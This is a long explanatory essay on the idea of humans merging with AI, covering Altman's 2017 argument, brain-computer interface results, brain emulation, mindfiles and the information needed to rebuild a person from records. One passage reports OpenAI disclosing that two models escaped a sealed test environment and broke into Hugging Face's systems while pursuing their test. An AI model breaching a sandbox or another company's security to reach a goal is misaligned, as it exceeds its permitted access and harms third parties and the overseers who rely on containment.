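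The name probably comes from *The Merge*, an essay that Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, posted in December 2017. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, usually between 2025 and 2075. He thought many of them had stopped saying "singularity" because the prospect now felt "uncomfortable and real". He expected the merge to be gradual and believed it had begun a few years earlier. It might involve electrodes in the brain, or people might simply become "really close friends with a chatbot".

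In *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) objected that Altman had replaced the singularity with a different idea, a speeding up of human intelligence, "which assumes the machines will want to bring us with them".

In January 2024, a surgeon and a robot in Phoenix, Arizona, implanted Neuralink's electrode threads in the motor cortex of Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed from the neck down in an accident. He became the first person to control a computer with the company's implant. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published that June, Kurzweil still predicted that nanobots would connect brains to computers in the 2030s. His date of 2029 for human-level AI no longer looked rash, since Musk was predicting 2025 and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it could come as early as 2026.

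In early 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, made a political case for merger in *Humanity's Next Leap*, published in Hyperdimensional. He expected everyone to command the equivalent of a company of ten AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand, and he doubted that unaided brains could follow what they were all doing. Most people he knew in Silicon Valley thought a merger was likely but felt awkward discussing it.

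In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that people might have to become "part-AI with some kind of Neuralink++". In January 2026 a startup called Merge Labs announced a seed round of $252 million. It hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. OpenAI invested in the company, and its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) names three scientists and three entrepreneurs as founders, including OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, "in a personal capacity".

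That April D. Scott Phoenix, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, told an audience at the TED conference in Vancouver that they would one day choose to have a chip in their brains. He said a colleague would get one first and they would hold out for a while, as they had with the smartphone, but then "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reprinted the quotation from a Politico article. In September Kurzweil joined a startup working on a brain-computer system that involves snorting nanoparticles, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

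### What drove the revival

Progress in AI did most to bring the idea back. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), that length rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

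These results are strong evidence for powerful AI but hardly any evidence for merger, and some count against it. In October 2026 Anthropic released a much faster method for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal version of its model Claude had found the core of that method with no human input, so joining a mathematician's brain to the model would not have helped. The evidence is better for the loosest kind of merger, the working partnership. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November.

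In his most quoted remark of the year, Altman said on a podcast on July 25, 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that Vinge's singularity requires machines that surpass people and improve themselves, and that OpenAI's models do neither. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. People have to start another training run to produce a better model.

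That is a fair description of how the models work, but an intelligence explosion of Good's kind needs only a machine that designs a better successor. Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write some of the software around them. How fast the human share of that work is shrinking matters more than whether the weights are frozen. They also argue that there is no single scale of intelligence for people and machines, which may be true, but a machine can take over mathematics without first beating people at everything else. The dispute is only about machines, so Altman could be right even if no human mind has merged with one.

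Fear of being left behind is a different kind of cause, one that explains why people would want to merge. Musk said he would increase production of Neuralink's implants in 2026 so that people could keep pace with superintelligent systems, and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build such systems, wants to put off having children until implants of this kind are available, as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported. This fear may be modest evidence that many people would merge if they could, which is Phoenix's point about smartphones. But people can try a smartphone without brain surgery, and they can stop using it if they regret buying it.

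Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025 at a valuation of $9 billion, and three rivals, Synchron, Precision Neuroscience and Paradromics, raised $325 million between them, according to the newsletter Stay Tuned with Preet Bharara. Merge Labs had a reported valuation of $850 million before it had fully launched, according to The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*. Most of this money pays for medical devices. A company that lets paralyzed people speak can repay its investors even if no healthy person ever buys an implant, so the sums are weak evidence that investors expect merger. Merge Labs is the exception, because its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. Its investors are betting on merger itself, though a seed investor expects most such bets to fail.

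The last reason people take merger seriously is the hope that it will help humanity survive the arrival of superhuman AI, or keep a particular person from dying. Altman has expressed both hopes, though neither is evidence that merger is possible. In a 2016 interview he called having his brain uploaded to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. Two years later he joined the waiting list of Nectome, a startup that plans to preserve the brains of dying customers so that someone may later read the memories in them.

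### Merge or be superseded

Altman's 2017 essay gives the best-known argument that people should merge with AI. Set out step by step, it goes like this:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI smarter than they are.
2. People and this AI will both want to be the dominant species.
3. Only one species can be dominant.
4. Two species that want the same thing, when only one can have it, will come into conflict.
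5. If people merge with the AI, there is one team and no conflict.
6. So a merge is probably the best outcome for people.

The alternative, in his words, is to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.

The first step of Altman's argument looks much stronger than it did in 2017. He supports it with a general rule, that science eventually achieves whatever physics permits, but the rule gives no dates. He ends the essay by asking for worldwide coordination, so he presumably thought governments could still change how AI arrives, if not whether it does.

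The argument depends most on its second step, which has the least support. Evolution gave people and wolves a drive to hold territory, but an AI system gets its goals from training and instructions. Riemer and Peter go further and say that today's models have only the goals people give them. Even so, the Hugging Face break-in shows how a conflict can start without any wish to dominate. By their own account, OpenAI's models were only trying to solve the test they had been given, and they breached another company's security to do it. This is a more ordinary cause of conflict than the one Altman gives, and a more ordinary remedy might work, such as better training or a secure sandbox.

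The fifth step depends on the vague word "merge". Altman says the merge has already started, citing as evidence that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds decide how they feel, and he had trouble resisting the internet. These are examples of software influencing people on behalf of the companies that wrote it, much as a slot machine influences a gambler. To end a conflict, a merge would have to give both sides the same interests, and neither a phone nor a friendly chatbot does that. Even a complete merge might not do so, since people fight wars despite having the same kind of brain.

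Sutskever's version is better because it doesn't rely on the idea of rival species. He hopes the first very powerful systems will care about sentient life, and he would like some cap on their power, but he worries about the long run. Suppose every person has an AI that does their bidding. It earns money for its owner, argues for the owner's interests in politics, and sends a short report on what it did. The owner says, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever thinks this is precarious, because the owner no longer takes part in anything and political arrangements don't last forever. If the owner were part AI, the AI's understanding would be "transmitted wholesale", and the owner would be fully involved again. He said twice that he didn't like this solution.

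The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that understanding can pass from a machine to a brain in that way. It also leaves out easier ways to keep people involved, such as laws that reserve certain decisions for them.

### Replacement, access and self-determination

In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that even Altman's best case, a merger with AI, would mean human extinction. An AI cannot become a biological human, Torres reasons, so the two could merge only if humans became digital. Digital people would belong to a different species, so *Homo sapiens* would be gone whether the AI killed everyone or everyone uploaded. Torres calls Altman's view "pro-extinctionist". Torres also warns that a tyrant could torture an uploaded person forever.

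This reads more into Altman than he wrote. He listed electrodes and chatbots as forms of the merge, with uploading as the extreme case. Kurzweil's broad definition of "human" would also cover uploaded people, so the two sides are partly arguing about what the word means. But a man who does not want to upload, and who learns that his species will continue as software, has lost something however "human" is defined.

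Torres also asks why the billionaires who control superhuman AI would let the world's poor join them. Kurzweil usually answers that only the rich can afford a technology while it works badly, and that it costs almost nothing by the time it works well, as happened with mobile phones. But phones became cheap because factories make them by the billion. An implant also requires surgery, which has not fallen in price the way electronics have. Merge Labs may avoid this problem if its molecules and ultrasound work.

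In *Why humans should merge with AI*, Phoenix answers the complaint about access by urging people to "eat the AI", much as one cell took in another about two billion years ago. The absorbed cell's descendants became mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy. According to Recall's summary of the talk, *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), he adds that such mergers fail when the parts stop holding together, so people must make this one together or not at all. But mitochondria are a discouraging precedent, because they have lost nearly all their genes, with 37 left in humans, and cannot live outside the cell. If the machine part of a joined mind keeps growing, as Kurzweil expects, the human part may become similarly reduced and dependent.

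Ball wants each person to decide whether and how to merge. He admits that the right to refuse worries him most, because he doubts that markets alone would protect it. Phoenix's own sales pitch supports that doubt. If people eventually accept an implant because colleagues with one outperform them, they have about as much choice as an office worker has about using email.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) attacks the related idea of a "handover", in which humanity survives in comfort but lets a benevolent AI direct its future. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that people who build AI often regard this as one of the better outcomes. She writes that one of them told her so matter-of-factly. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to it. She also quotes Musk calling the spread of superintelligence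 to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Altman had used the same image in 2017 to describe the fate he wanted people to avoid.

Merger is supposed to be the alternative to handover, so its proponents can use Teslo's criticism to support their case. Sutskever wants people to become part AI so that they remain participants. Whether they would depends on which part of the joined mind makes the decisions. If the machine part does nearly all the thinking, the person may have no more say than the comfortable subjects of a benevolent AI, and may find that lack of say harder to notice.

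### The slowest member of the team

Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less, because the remaining part takes up more and more of the total time. Suppose the human part of a job takes a fraction *h* of the original time and cannot be sped up. If a machine does the rest *k* times faster than before, the whole job goes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*) times faster, which never exceeds 1/*h*, however large *k* becomes.

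Take a report that used to need 100 hours of work, 10 of which a woman spends on decisions that she will not delegate.

| Speed of the machine's part | Machine's hours | Her hours | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.09 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Going from a thousandfold speedup to an infinitely fast machine saves her about five minutes. Running many reports at once does not get around the limit either, because each one needs 10 hours of her time. In a 2,000-hour working year, she could finish 20 reports the old way and can finish at most 200 now.

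A brain-computer interface could shorten only some of those 10 hours. If she spends four of them reading the screen and typing, a perfect interface would leave six hours of thinking and raise the limit from 10 to about 17. Even that may be too high. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimated that people act at around 10 bits a second in tasks such as typing, speaking and playing video games, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. They argued that the brain itself limits this rate and that a faster interface would not remove the limit.

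Proponents reasonably reply that the human share is not fixed. The same woman could spend her 10 hours directing a project that would once have taken 10,000 hours, raising the limit to a thousandfold. Executives already work like this. But her share of the work would fall from a tenth to a thousandth, bringing her close to the owner who reads a report and says to keep it up.

Amdahl's law therefore supports one reason for merging and undermines another. A tenfold advantage over colleagues would be enormous, so Phoenix may be right that people would feel pressure to adopt whatever provides it. But Musk wants people to merge to keep pace with AI, and a merged person who still does any of the thinking at human speed would fall behind an AI system with no human part to slow it down. The law concerns only speed, though, and some people might accept a slower system because a person's judgment makes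 it wiser or safer.

### What brain-computer interfaces can do

The best evidence of what an implant can do in daily life comes from one man. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. The disease has paralyzed him and badly slurred his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speaking. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

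He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job with it. His care partners spent about 20 minutes a day connecting the wires that run through his skin. He could then use the system alone for up to 19 hours. He produced nearly two million words at an average of 56 words a minute. By his own strict ratings, the software got 53 percent of sentences exactly right and another 26 percent mostly right, and he corrected 13 percent himself. When the researchers asked him to read sentences aloud from a screen as best he could, the software got more than 99 percent of the words right, but he spoke at only about 31 words a minute.

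Accuracy has improved quickly. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, lists a 2023 study in which a comparable system got nearly one word in four wrong. The review also shows that accuracy depends heavily on the patient. In another 2026 study, on a person who had long been unable to speak and relied on a ventilator, the system got 22 percent of words wrong even with a vocabulary of 50 words. Each of these studies had a single participant.

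Other implants decode attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), the faster of two paralyzed participants reached 22 words a minute. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports a record of 78 words a minute for an implant with a small vocabulary, and also gives the speeds of ordinary conversation and smartphone typing.

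| Method | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |
| Speech implant, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 |
| Speech implant in daily use at home (Card and colleagues) | 56 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 |
| Implant that decodes attempted typing | 22 |

The man with ALS communicates at about a third of the speed of conversation, which is faster than most people type on a phone. This is a great gain for him, but a healthy person can already talk to a computer and would communicate more slowly this way.

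Cursor control leads to the same conclusion. According to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), Neuralink's implant has reached 8.0 bits a second, compared with about 10 for an ordinary mouse and 8 to 12 for a Meta wristband that reads muscle signals through the skin. Card and colleagues measured 2.9 bits a second for their participant, whose electrodes were in the speech area. All these rates are well below the 100 bits a second that Vinge thought useful in 1993.

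Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a far higher rate for the company's own device, over 200 bits a second. The company played sequences of tones to sheep and worked out from activity in the auditory cortex which tones they had heard. This measures how much information the electrodes can pick up, not how fast someone could deliberately communicate through the device.

Comparisons in bits are generally misleading. *Emerging Natural User Interfaces in Mobile Computing* (2019) puts human speech at 40 to 60 bits a second, while Zheng and Meister get about 13 because they count only about one bit per letter, since English is so predictable. The field still has no agreed unit, and *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) proposes one.

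Few people have these devices. Neuralink had worked with a little over 30 participants when it announced, on November 25, 2026, that US regulators had approved its first pivotal trial. A company needs this kind of late-stage study before it can seek permission to sell an implant. The implant remains investigational, and the company did not say how many people would take part in the trial or for how long (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

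All of these systems read attempts to move and carry those signals out of the brain. The man with ALS has to decide what to say and then try to say it, as he would without the implant. Getting information into the brain is much harder. Cochlear implants have given a sense of hearing to about a million people, and experimental implants can make blind people see spots of light, but no device can put a sentence into someone's mind, let alone an understanding of a situation. Sutskever's "Neuralink++" would have to do that, and in 2026 nobody knows how to build it.

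A slow connection can convey more if the computer at the other end has a better model of the user. Picking one word from 125,000 equally likely ones takes about 17 bits, or nearly six seconds at 2.9 bits a second. If a language model already gives the right word a probability of one half, confirming it takes one bit, or about a third of a second. OpenAI expects interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent, adapt to individuals" and cope with noisy signals. A model that knew a particular person well enough to guess their next sentence could therefore improve communication more than adding another thousand electrodes would.

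But less of each message would then come from the person. The speech system's language model already produces fluent sentences that its user did not quite intend, such as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated as mostly correct.

### Where brain emulation stands

Uploading would escape Amdahl's limit, because the human part would run on a computer and could speed up along with everything else, but it is much further off. Biologists published the wiring diagram of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and they still have no simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The fruit fly diagram of 2024 covers about 140,000 neurons. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar and begins to feed. This success is still far from a working copy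 of one particular fly, including what it has learned.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. In 2025 an American project called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. A year earlier a team from Harvard and Google had mapped a similar volume of human cortex, and the images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole human brain is roughly 1.2 million times larger, so imaging it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes.

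Even a complete set of images would leave out information that a working copy needs, such as how strongly each connection acts and how chemical signals change it from moment to moment. The philosopher Susan Schneider told TNW (2019) that a radical merger might destroy the brain, and that the self may depend on the brain. Current imaging methods do destroy it, because technicians have to cut the tissue into slices thousands of times thinner than a millimeter. For now, a person who wants a copy can only arrange to have their brain stored after death and hope that someone later learns how to read it.

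## Rebuilding a person from records, and how much information that takes

A record is much easier to store than a brain. From the 1990s on, several people collected questionnaires, emails, recordings and family papers, many of them hoping that a future machine would turn these into a working model of their owner. Alexey Turchin's *Digital Immortality* defines its title term as collecting information about a person so that a future superintelligent AI can resurrect them. The early collectors had no software that could test whether a model could reproduce a person, but they did find out what a record contains and how large it is, which limits what any model could learn from it.

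### Questionnaires and lifelogs

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge tried to capture personalities by asking people thousands of questions. Bainbridge (2006) describes an online survey, supported by the National Geographic Society, that asked what the world would be like in a century. About 20,000 people responded, and he picked out 2,000 distinct predictions from their answers. Anyone who wanted to archive their personality could rate each prediction twice, for how good it would be and how likely it was. From these ratings he could measure a person's optimism in twenty areas of life, or assemble their private utopia from the predictions they rated good but unlikely.

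Ten more modules, on subjects such as beliefs, food and word associations, brought the total to 44,000 ratings. At five seconds each, that is about 61 hours. Another program, still in development, would have people rate 4,000 standard events for 20 emotions and then do the same for 1,000 episodes from their own lives, which would add 100,000 ratings.

This record of stated opinions is thorough, but Bainbridge knew it was incomplete. People may not notice, and so cannot report, habits such as always walking home by the same route. He considered using psychoanalytic interviews to learn how someone deals with other people, but he thought them inefficient and subjective. He imagined video games that would put the person in challenging situations and record what they did.

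In *Digital Immortality* (2001), the Microsoft researchers Gordon Bell and Jim Gray distinguished two kinds of immortality. In the one-way kind, a person's ideas reach later generations, as Shakespeare's have. In the two-way kind, which they thought would be possible within the century, part of the person goes on learning and can talk with those generations. They calculated that every conversation a person ever hears would fit in less than a terabyte. Their example of a talking avatar was an Einstein made at Carnegie Mellon, in which an actor answered viewers' questions by reading quotations from Einstein's writings. Bell and Gray wrote that the real question was whether such a program could learn enough to "stay current". The Einstein avatar could repeat his views on physics in 1935 but could not form a view on anything later.

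Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006), in *MyLifeBits*, report an experiment with Bell himself as the subject. He digitized his papers, photographs, letters and home movies, and their software also captured web pages, phone calls, instant messages, and mouse and keyboard activity. By November 2005 the archive held 107.6 gigabytes. Video took up 61.3 gigabytes, and the text of 97,271 emails took up only 0.3. Other people presumably wrote a good share of the emails.

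MyLifeBits was a memory aid and was not designed to predict what Bell would say next. A user could find out which tile a builder had used in an old renovation, or look up a document by remembering that he had read it in Boston. When a disk failure destroyed four months of one author's saved web pages, the team compared the loss to having one's memories taken away. The system's "killer app" was a screensaver that showed random photos and video clips, because the collection had grown so large that its owner would never search for most of it.

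### Mindfiles and BINA48

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer who had founded a satellite radio company and a drug company, introduced the terms "mindfile" and "mindware". A mindfile is a person's collected digital record, and mindware is the future software that would turn it into a conscious mind. According to Artpublika Magazine's *Building Consciousness in BINA48*, her Terasem Movement Foundation exists to test two hypotheses: that a mindfile and mindware together can make a "conscious analog" of a person, and that people can download this analog into a body. Terasem's free website, LifeNaut, stores the mindfiles. Seven Days reports that from 2010 users could also pay $99 to have Terasem keep cells from inside their cheek in liquid nitrogen.

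Terasem's best-known demonstration is BINA48, a robotic head and shoulders modeled on Rothblatt's wife, Bina, which Hanson Robotics completed in 2010. The robot has facial recognition, a synthetic voice and internet access. Terasem had already used the name in 2007 for a fictitious defendant in a mock trial, where, according to *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, the judge asked whether the case amounted to "suing a toaster oven". *mindfiles mindware mindclones ai in 2012* (Reinhard, 2025) compares the transfer of Bina's memories, beliefs and personality to backing up computer files. The comparison is misleading because the files contain only what Bina said about her memories and beliefs, and copying them to a robot doesn't make it remember or believe anything.

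Rothblatt has been more careful, telling Communications of the ACM that even an entire data set about someone is "still not a repetition of that individual", and that she would need algorithms to tie the data together. Conversations with only the robot built in Bina Rothblatt's likeness cannot show how much of her it captures. She was alive when it was built, so researchers could have asked both of them the same new questions and counted the matching answers.

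In Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025), the neuroradiologist Ruben Novoa, a Terasem officer, writes that no true mindware exists yet. He still advises people to start a mindfile now and spend twenty minutes a day on it for about five years, or roughly 600 hours. He recommends keeping a diary, filming short clips of everyday behavior and completing Bainbridge's questionnaires, which LifeNaut now hosts in expanded form.

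### The chatbot made from Fredric Kurzweil's papers

Ray Kurzweil went further and built a program that answered questions. His father, Fredric, was a conductor and pianist who escaped from Vienna in 1938 and died in 1970, when Ray was 22. Stanford Magazine's *Hello Again* recounts how Ray's daughter Amy, a cartoonist, gathered and digitized thousands of Fredric's documents, many of them handwritten, including lecture notes and love letters. Work on the chatbot, which the family called Fredbot, began in 2016.

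Ray said that people could ask it anything and it would answer "something similar to what I remember he would have said", according to Michigan Public (2023). He could test the likeness only against memories more than forty years old. Amy could not check it because she was born more than a decade after Fredric died (GPB, *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'*).

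Fredbot replied with sentences that Fredric had written. In an example from KPBS (2023), Amy asked what he loved most about music, and the program answered that melody "makes the most direct appeal" and is what people generally remember, whistle and hum. The style matches Fredric's exactly because the words are his, but the reply reads like part of a lecture about audiences rather than an account of what he loved. A program like this also cannot produce a thought that its subject never wrote down. Fredbot used none of Fredric's music either, although Amy said that her grandfather was shy and fully expressed himself only through music.

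### Chalmers on reconstruction

In 2010, David Chalmers suggested that a superintelligence might reconstruct a person from records. He relied on the fact that human beings are built alike, so general knowledge of people reduces the information needed from the records. He thought extensive video and detailed brain images might in principle be enough to create something close to a functional isomorph, a system with the same functional organization as the original person. Whether it would be the same person is a separate question.

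Chalmers also wondered why anyone in the future would bother to reconstruct someone, given that billions of people have lived and died. He planned to keep writing about the subject, so that his successors might reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong". This would also enlarge his record, but he did not estimate how large a record a reconstruction would need.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a woman leaves behind a gigabyte of plain text. That is about 170 million words, which would take her more than nine years to type at 100 words a minute, eight hours a day. A computer normally uses eight bits to store each character, but English is so predictable that, by Claude Shannon's estimate, each character carries only about one bit of information. At that rate, the woman's gigabyte holds about 10⁹ bits of information. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses Shannon's figure in *How Complex Are Individual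 Differences?* to estimate how much information a lifetime of reading conveys.

Her brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. In a 2015 study that Gwern cites, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that the strength of each synapse carries about 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 26 levels. At that rate, her synapses hold about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, 470,000 times as much as the text.

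The table compares several records with that total. Each of Bainbridge's ratings is treated as a choice among eight options, which carries at most three bits, and each character of text is counted as one bit.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Bainbridge's 44,000 ratings | 130,000 |
| The text of Bell's emails | 300 million |
| One gigabyte of text | 1 billion |
| Typing at 100 words a minute for every waking moment of 80 years | 22 billion |
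| Strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses | 470 trillion |

A string of *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. The woman's gigabyte could therefore supply at most about two millionths of the information needed to fix the strength of every synapse, and the lifetime of nonstop typing about a twenty-thousandth. Both fractions are too high, because they leave out the information about which neurons each synapse connects. *Whole Brain Emulation*, the 2008 roadmap from which Gwern takes several estimates, assumes ten times as many connections.

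So text cannot specify a brain, no matter how intelligent the program that reads it. If thinking like a particular person required a copy of every connection in their brain, no model could learn to do it from text.

### What people have in common

Rebuilding a person may not require specifying a brain from scratch, because people's brains share most of their structure. Gwern asks how many bits it would take to turn an average brain into a particular one, and the human genome shows why the number could be small. A complete genome takes one to three gigabytes to store, but a biologist who already has a reference genome needs to store only the differences. Those take about 125 megabytes with one method and perhaps a few megabytes with better ones. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people could serve as the equivalent reference for a model of one person.

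Much of the brain's capacity may also hold information that isn't specific to the person. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton points out that a person has about 10¹⁴ synapses but lives for only about 10⁹ seconds, which is far too little time to set them all through explicit lessons. He concludes that the brain must learn a great deal from raw perception. Gwern adds that people perceive much the same world and even fall for the same optical illusions, so much of what they learn this way should be similar.

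In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on reading and recognizing pictures to estimate that a mature adult's memory holds around a billion bits. That equals the information in a gigabyte of text, but a gigabyte of a person's records would not hold everything they know, because the contents are different. The woman remembers the layout of her childhood kitchen and the sound of her father's cough, while her gigabyte includes thousands of messages about when to meet.

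Gwern argues that measures such as intelligence and personality predict so much about people, and that many such measures would fit into a single kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) puts the major categories of difference, such as personality and moral values, at "perhaps kilobits". A few kilobits can hold many measurements. Sorting people into 32 equal groups by how sociable they are takes five bits per person, so 2,000 bits would be enough to place someone on 400 unrelated scales. Bainbridge's questionnaires collect up to 65 times as much information.

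A description of this kind may be enough to predict how someone will vote or whether they will enjoy a party, but it is coarse, and programs don't yet extract even that much reliably. In one study Gwern cites, a small sample of Facebook posts predicted 13 percent of the variation in people's measured intelligence and 9 to 17 percent of the variation in each of five major personality traits. Gwern accepts that knowing these traits is "nowhere near enough" for continuity of personal identity.

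Some of what the traits fail to predict is noise. People give different answers to the same personality test on different days, and Gwern reasonably argues that a model does not need to reproduce those fluctuations. Memories are harder to compress than traits, because traits are related to one another and to things like age and upbringing. A model cannot infer from general knowledge the name of a man's first dog or what his brother said to him in the hospital, though either could affect what he thinks next. Gwern calculates that a person who reviewed flashcards for ten minutes a day throughout life could retain at most about 240 megabytes of facts, or nearly two billion bits. That is about a million times the 2,000 bits in the example above.

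The kilobit estimate is therefore plausible for a person's general leanings but far too low for their new thoughts, which draw on particular memories. A record of a billion bits could hold many of those memories if the person wrote them down.

### The most a model can know

Information theory states the limit exactly. Let *P* be the facts about how one person thinks, *G* be knowledge of people in general, *R* be the person's record and *M* be a model of the person. The builder makes *M* from *G* and *R*, perhaps with the help of some random numbers. Then:

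*I*(*P*; *M* | *G*) ≤ *I*(*P*; *R* | *G*) ≤ *H*(*R* | *G*)

The first term is the number of bits the model contains about this person beyond what general knowledge provides. The second is the same quantity for the record. The third is the amount of information in the record that general knowledge could not predict, including information about the weather, the news and other people. The first inequality is the data-processing inequality, which means that processing can lose information about the source but cannot add any. So, beyond general knowledge, a model can hold no more information about this person than their record does.

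Two men might leave the same kind of letters about their long marriages, though one stayed because he loved his wife and the other because he was afraid of living alone. If both motives produce exactly the same letters, and 80 percent of the men who write them stayed for love, a model that always answers "love" will be right about 80 percent of these men. That accuracy looks impressive, but the model has learned nothing from the letters about which motive a particular man had, and a superintelligence that read them would do no better.

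Better general knowledge can raise the limit by making an old record more informative. Most readers would learn nothing from the fact that a man's handwriting shrank over several years, but a neurologist might recognize an early sign of Parkinson's disease. This is the best argument for Chalmers's optimism, since a superintelligence might notice thousands of such clues. A different kind of record could also raise the limit. In Greg Egan's 1990 story "Learning to Be Me", a device in the skull spends years training itself to copy the brain beside it, which gives it far more information than letters would.

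### What a record leaves out

Bell's software could log every key he pressed but not the thoughts he kept to himself. Gwern answers that anything important should show up in its effects. Suppose a man's parents abused him and he has never been able to form a romantic relationship since. On this view, a model doesn't need a record of the abuse, which he may not even remember, because the inability is what matters and his record will show it.

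This works as long as his life goes on as before. However, the same record could belong to a painfully shy man, or to one still in love with somebody who died. A model could correctly predict for decades that all three men would spend their Saturday evenings alone. But they would probably behave very differently at the funeral of the first man's father, so the reason a man is alone may affect the most important prediction even if it makes no difference to a thousand ordinary ones.

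People also edit their records. Novoa observes that they often present an idealized version of themselves on social media, and he worries that leaving painful experiences out of a mindfile might distort the reconstructed personality. These gaps are not random, so collecting more of the same material does not fill them. If a woman never mentions her debts in her letters to her sister, another thousand of those letters won't mention them either.

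Other people's records can help rebuild a person. According to research that Gwern cites, much of the information in a person's tweets can be extracted from the tweets of the accounts they interact with. Bainbridge, writing in the same 2025 journal as Novoa, proposes linking the archives of relatives and friends, using his own family as an example. The family thought their Connecticut house, Bailiwick, was named after the circus owner James Bailey, until a local historian sent Bainbridge evidence that Benoni Baley had built it in 1743. But correcting a record can make a model of a person less faithful, because if an aunt died believing the circus story, a model of her should reproduce that belief.

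Rare situations are the hardest gap to fill by recording more of someone's life. Suppose a man drinks coffee on about 90 percent of mornings and tea on the rest. After 100 mornings, an observer's estimate of that rate is typically off by about 3 percentage points. After 10,000 mornings, or about 27 years, it is off by about 0.3 points. Information about the rate grows with half the base-2 logarithm of the number of mornings, so the last 9,900 mornings add only about 3.3 bits. The recordings keep growing by gigabytes, but most of the added data is repetition or concerns the man's surroundings.

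In the same 27 years, a close friend might have asked him to lie to the police once, or never. Gwern once expected more from lifelogging, but now thinks it is probably less crucial because people spend so little time doing unusual things, answering strange hypothetical questions or examining their own preferences. A minute spent answering a well-chosen question might reveal more about the man than another year of recording his daily routine.

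## Language models that imitate one writer, 2015 to 2026

Bell, Bainbridge and the other early collectors had records of a person but no software that could learn to write from them. Since 2015, hobbyists and researchers have trained or prompted neural networks to write like particular people. Most of them tested style, the easiest of the four grades of reproduction, and their results look contradictory. Expert readers have preferred a model's imitations of famous novelists to imitations by skilled human writers, but other models cannot write a product review that passes for an ordinary Amazon customer's.

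### Early imitations

In 2015 Gwern trained a small neural network to predict text one character at a time, using about thirty books from Project Gutenberg, each by a different author. Every line of the training text began with its author's name, so typing a name made the network write in that author's style. The output often looked like the right writer's work but rarely made sense for long. In 2019 Gwern retrained OpenAI's GPT-2 on a large collection of poetry, and it wrote passable verse. GPT-3, released in 2020, could imitate well-known authors without retraining. When Gwern prompted it for parodies of Harry Potter in the styles of famous writers, it wrote a Hemingway version in short, flat sentences.

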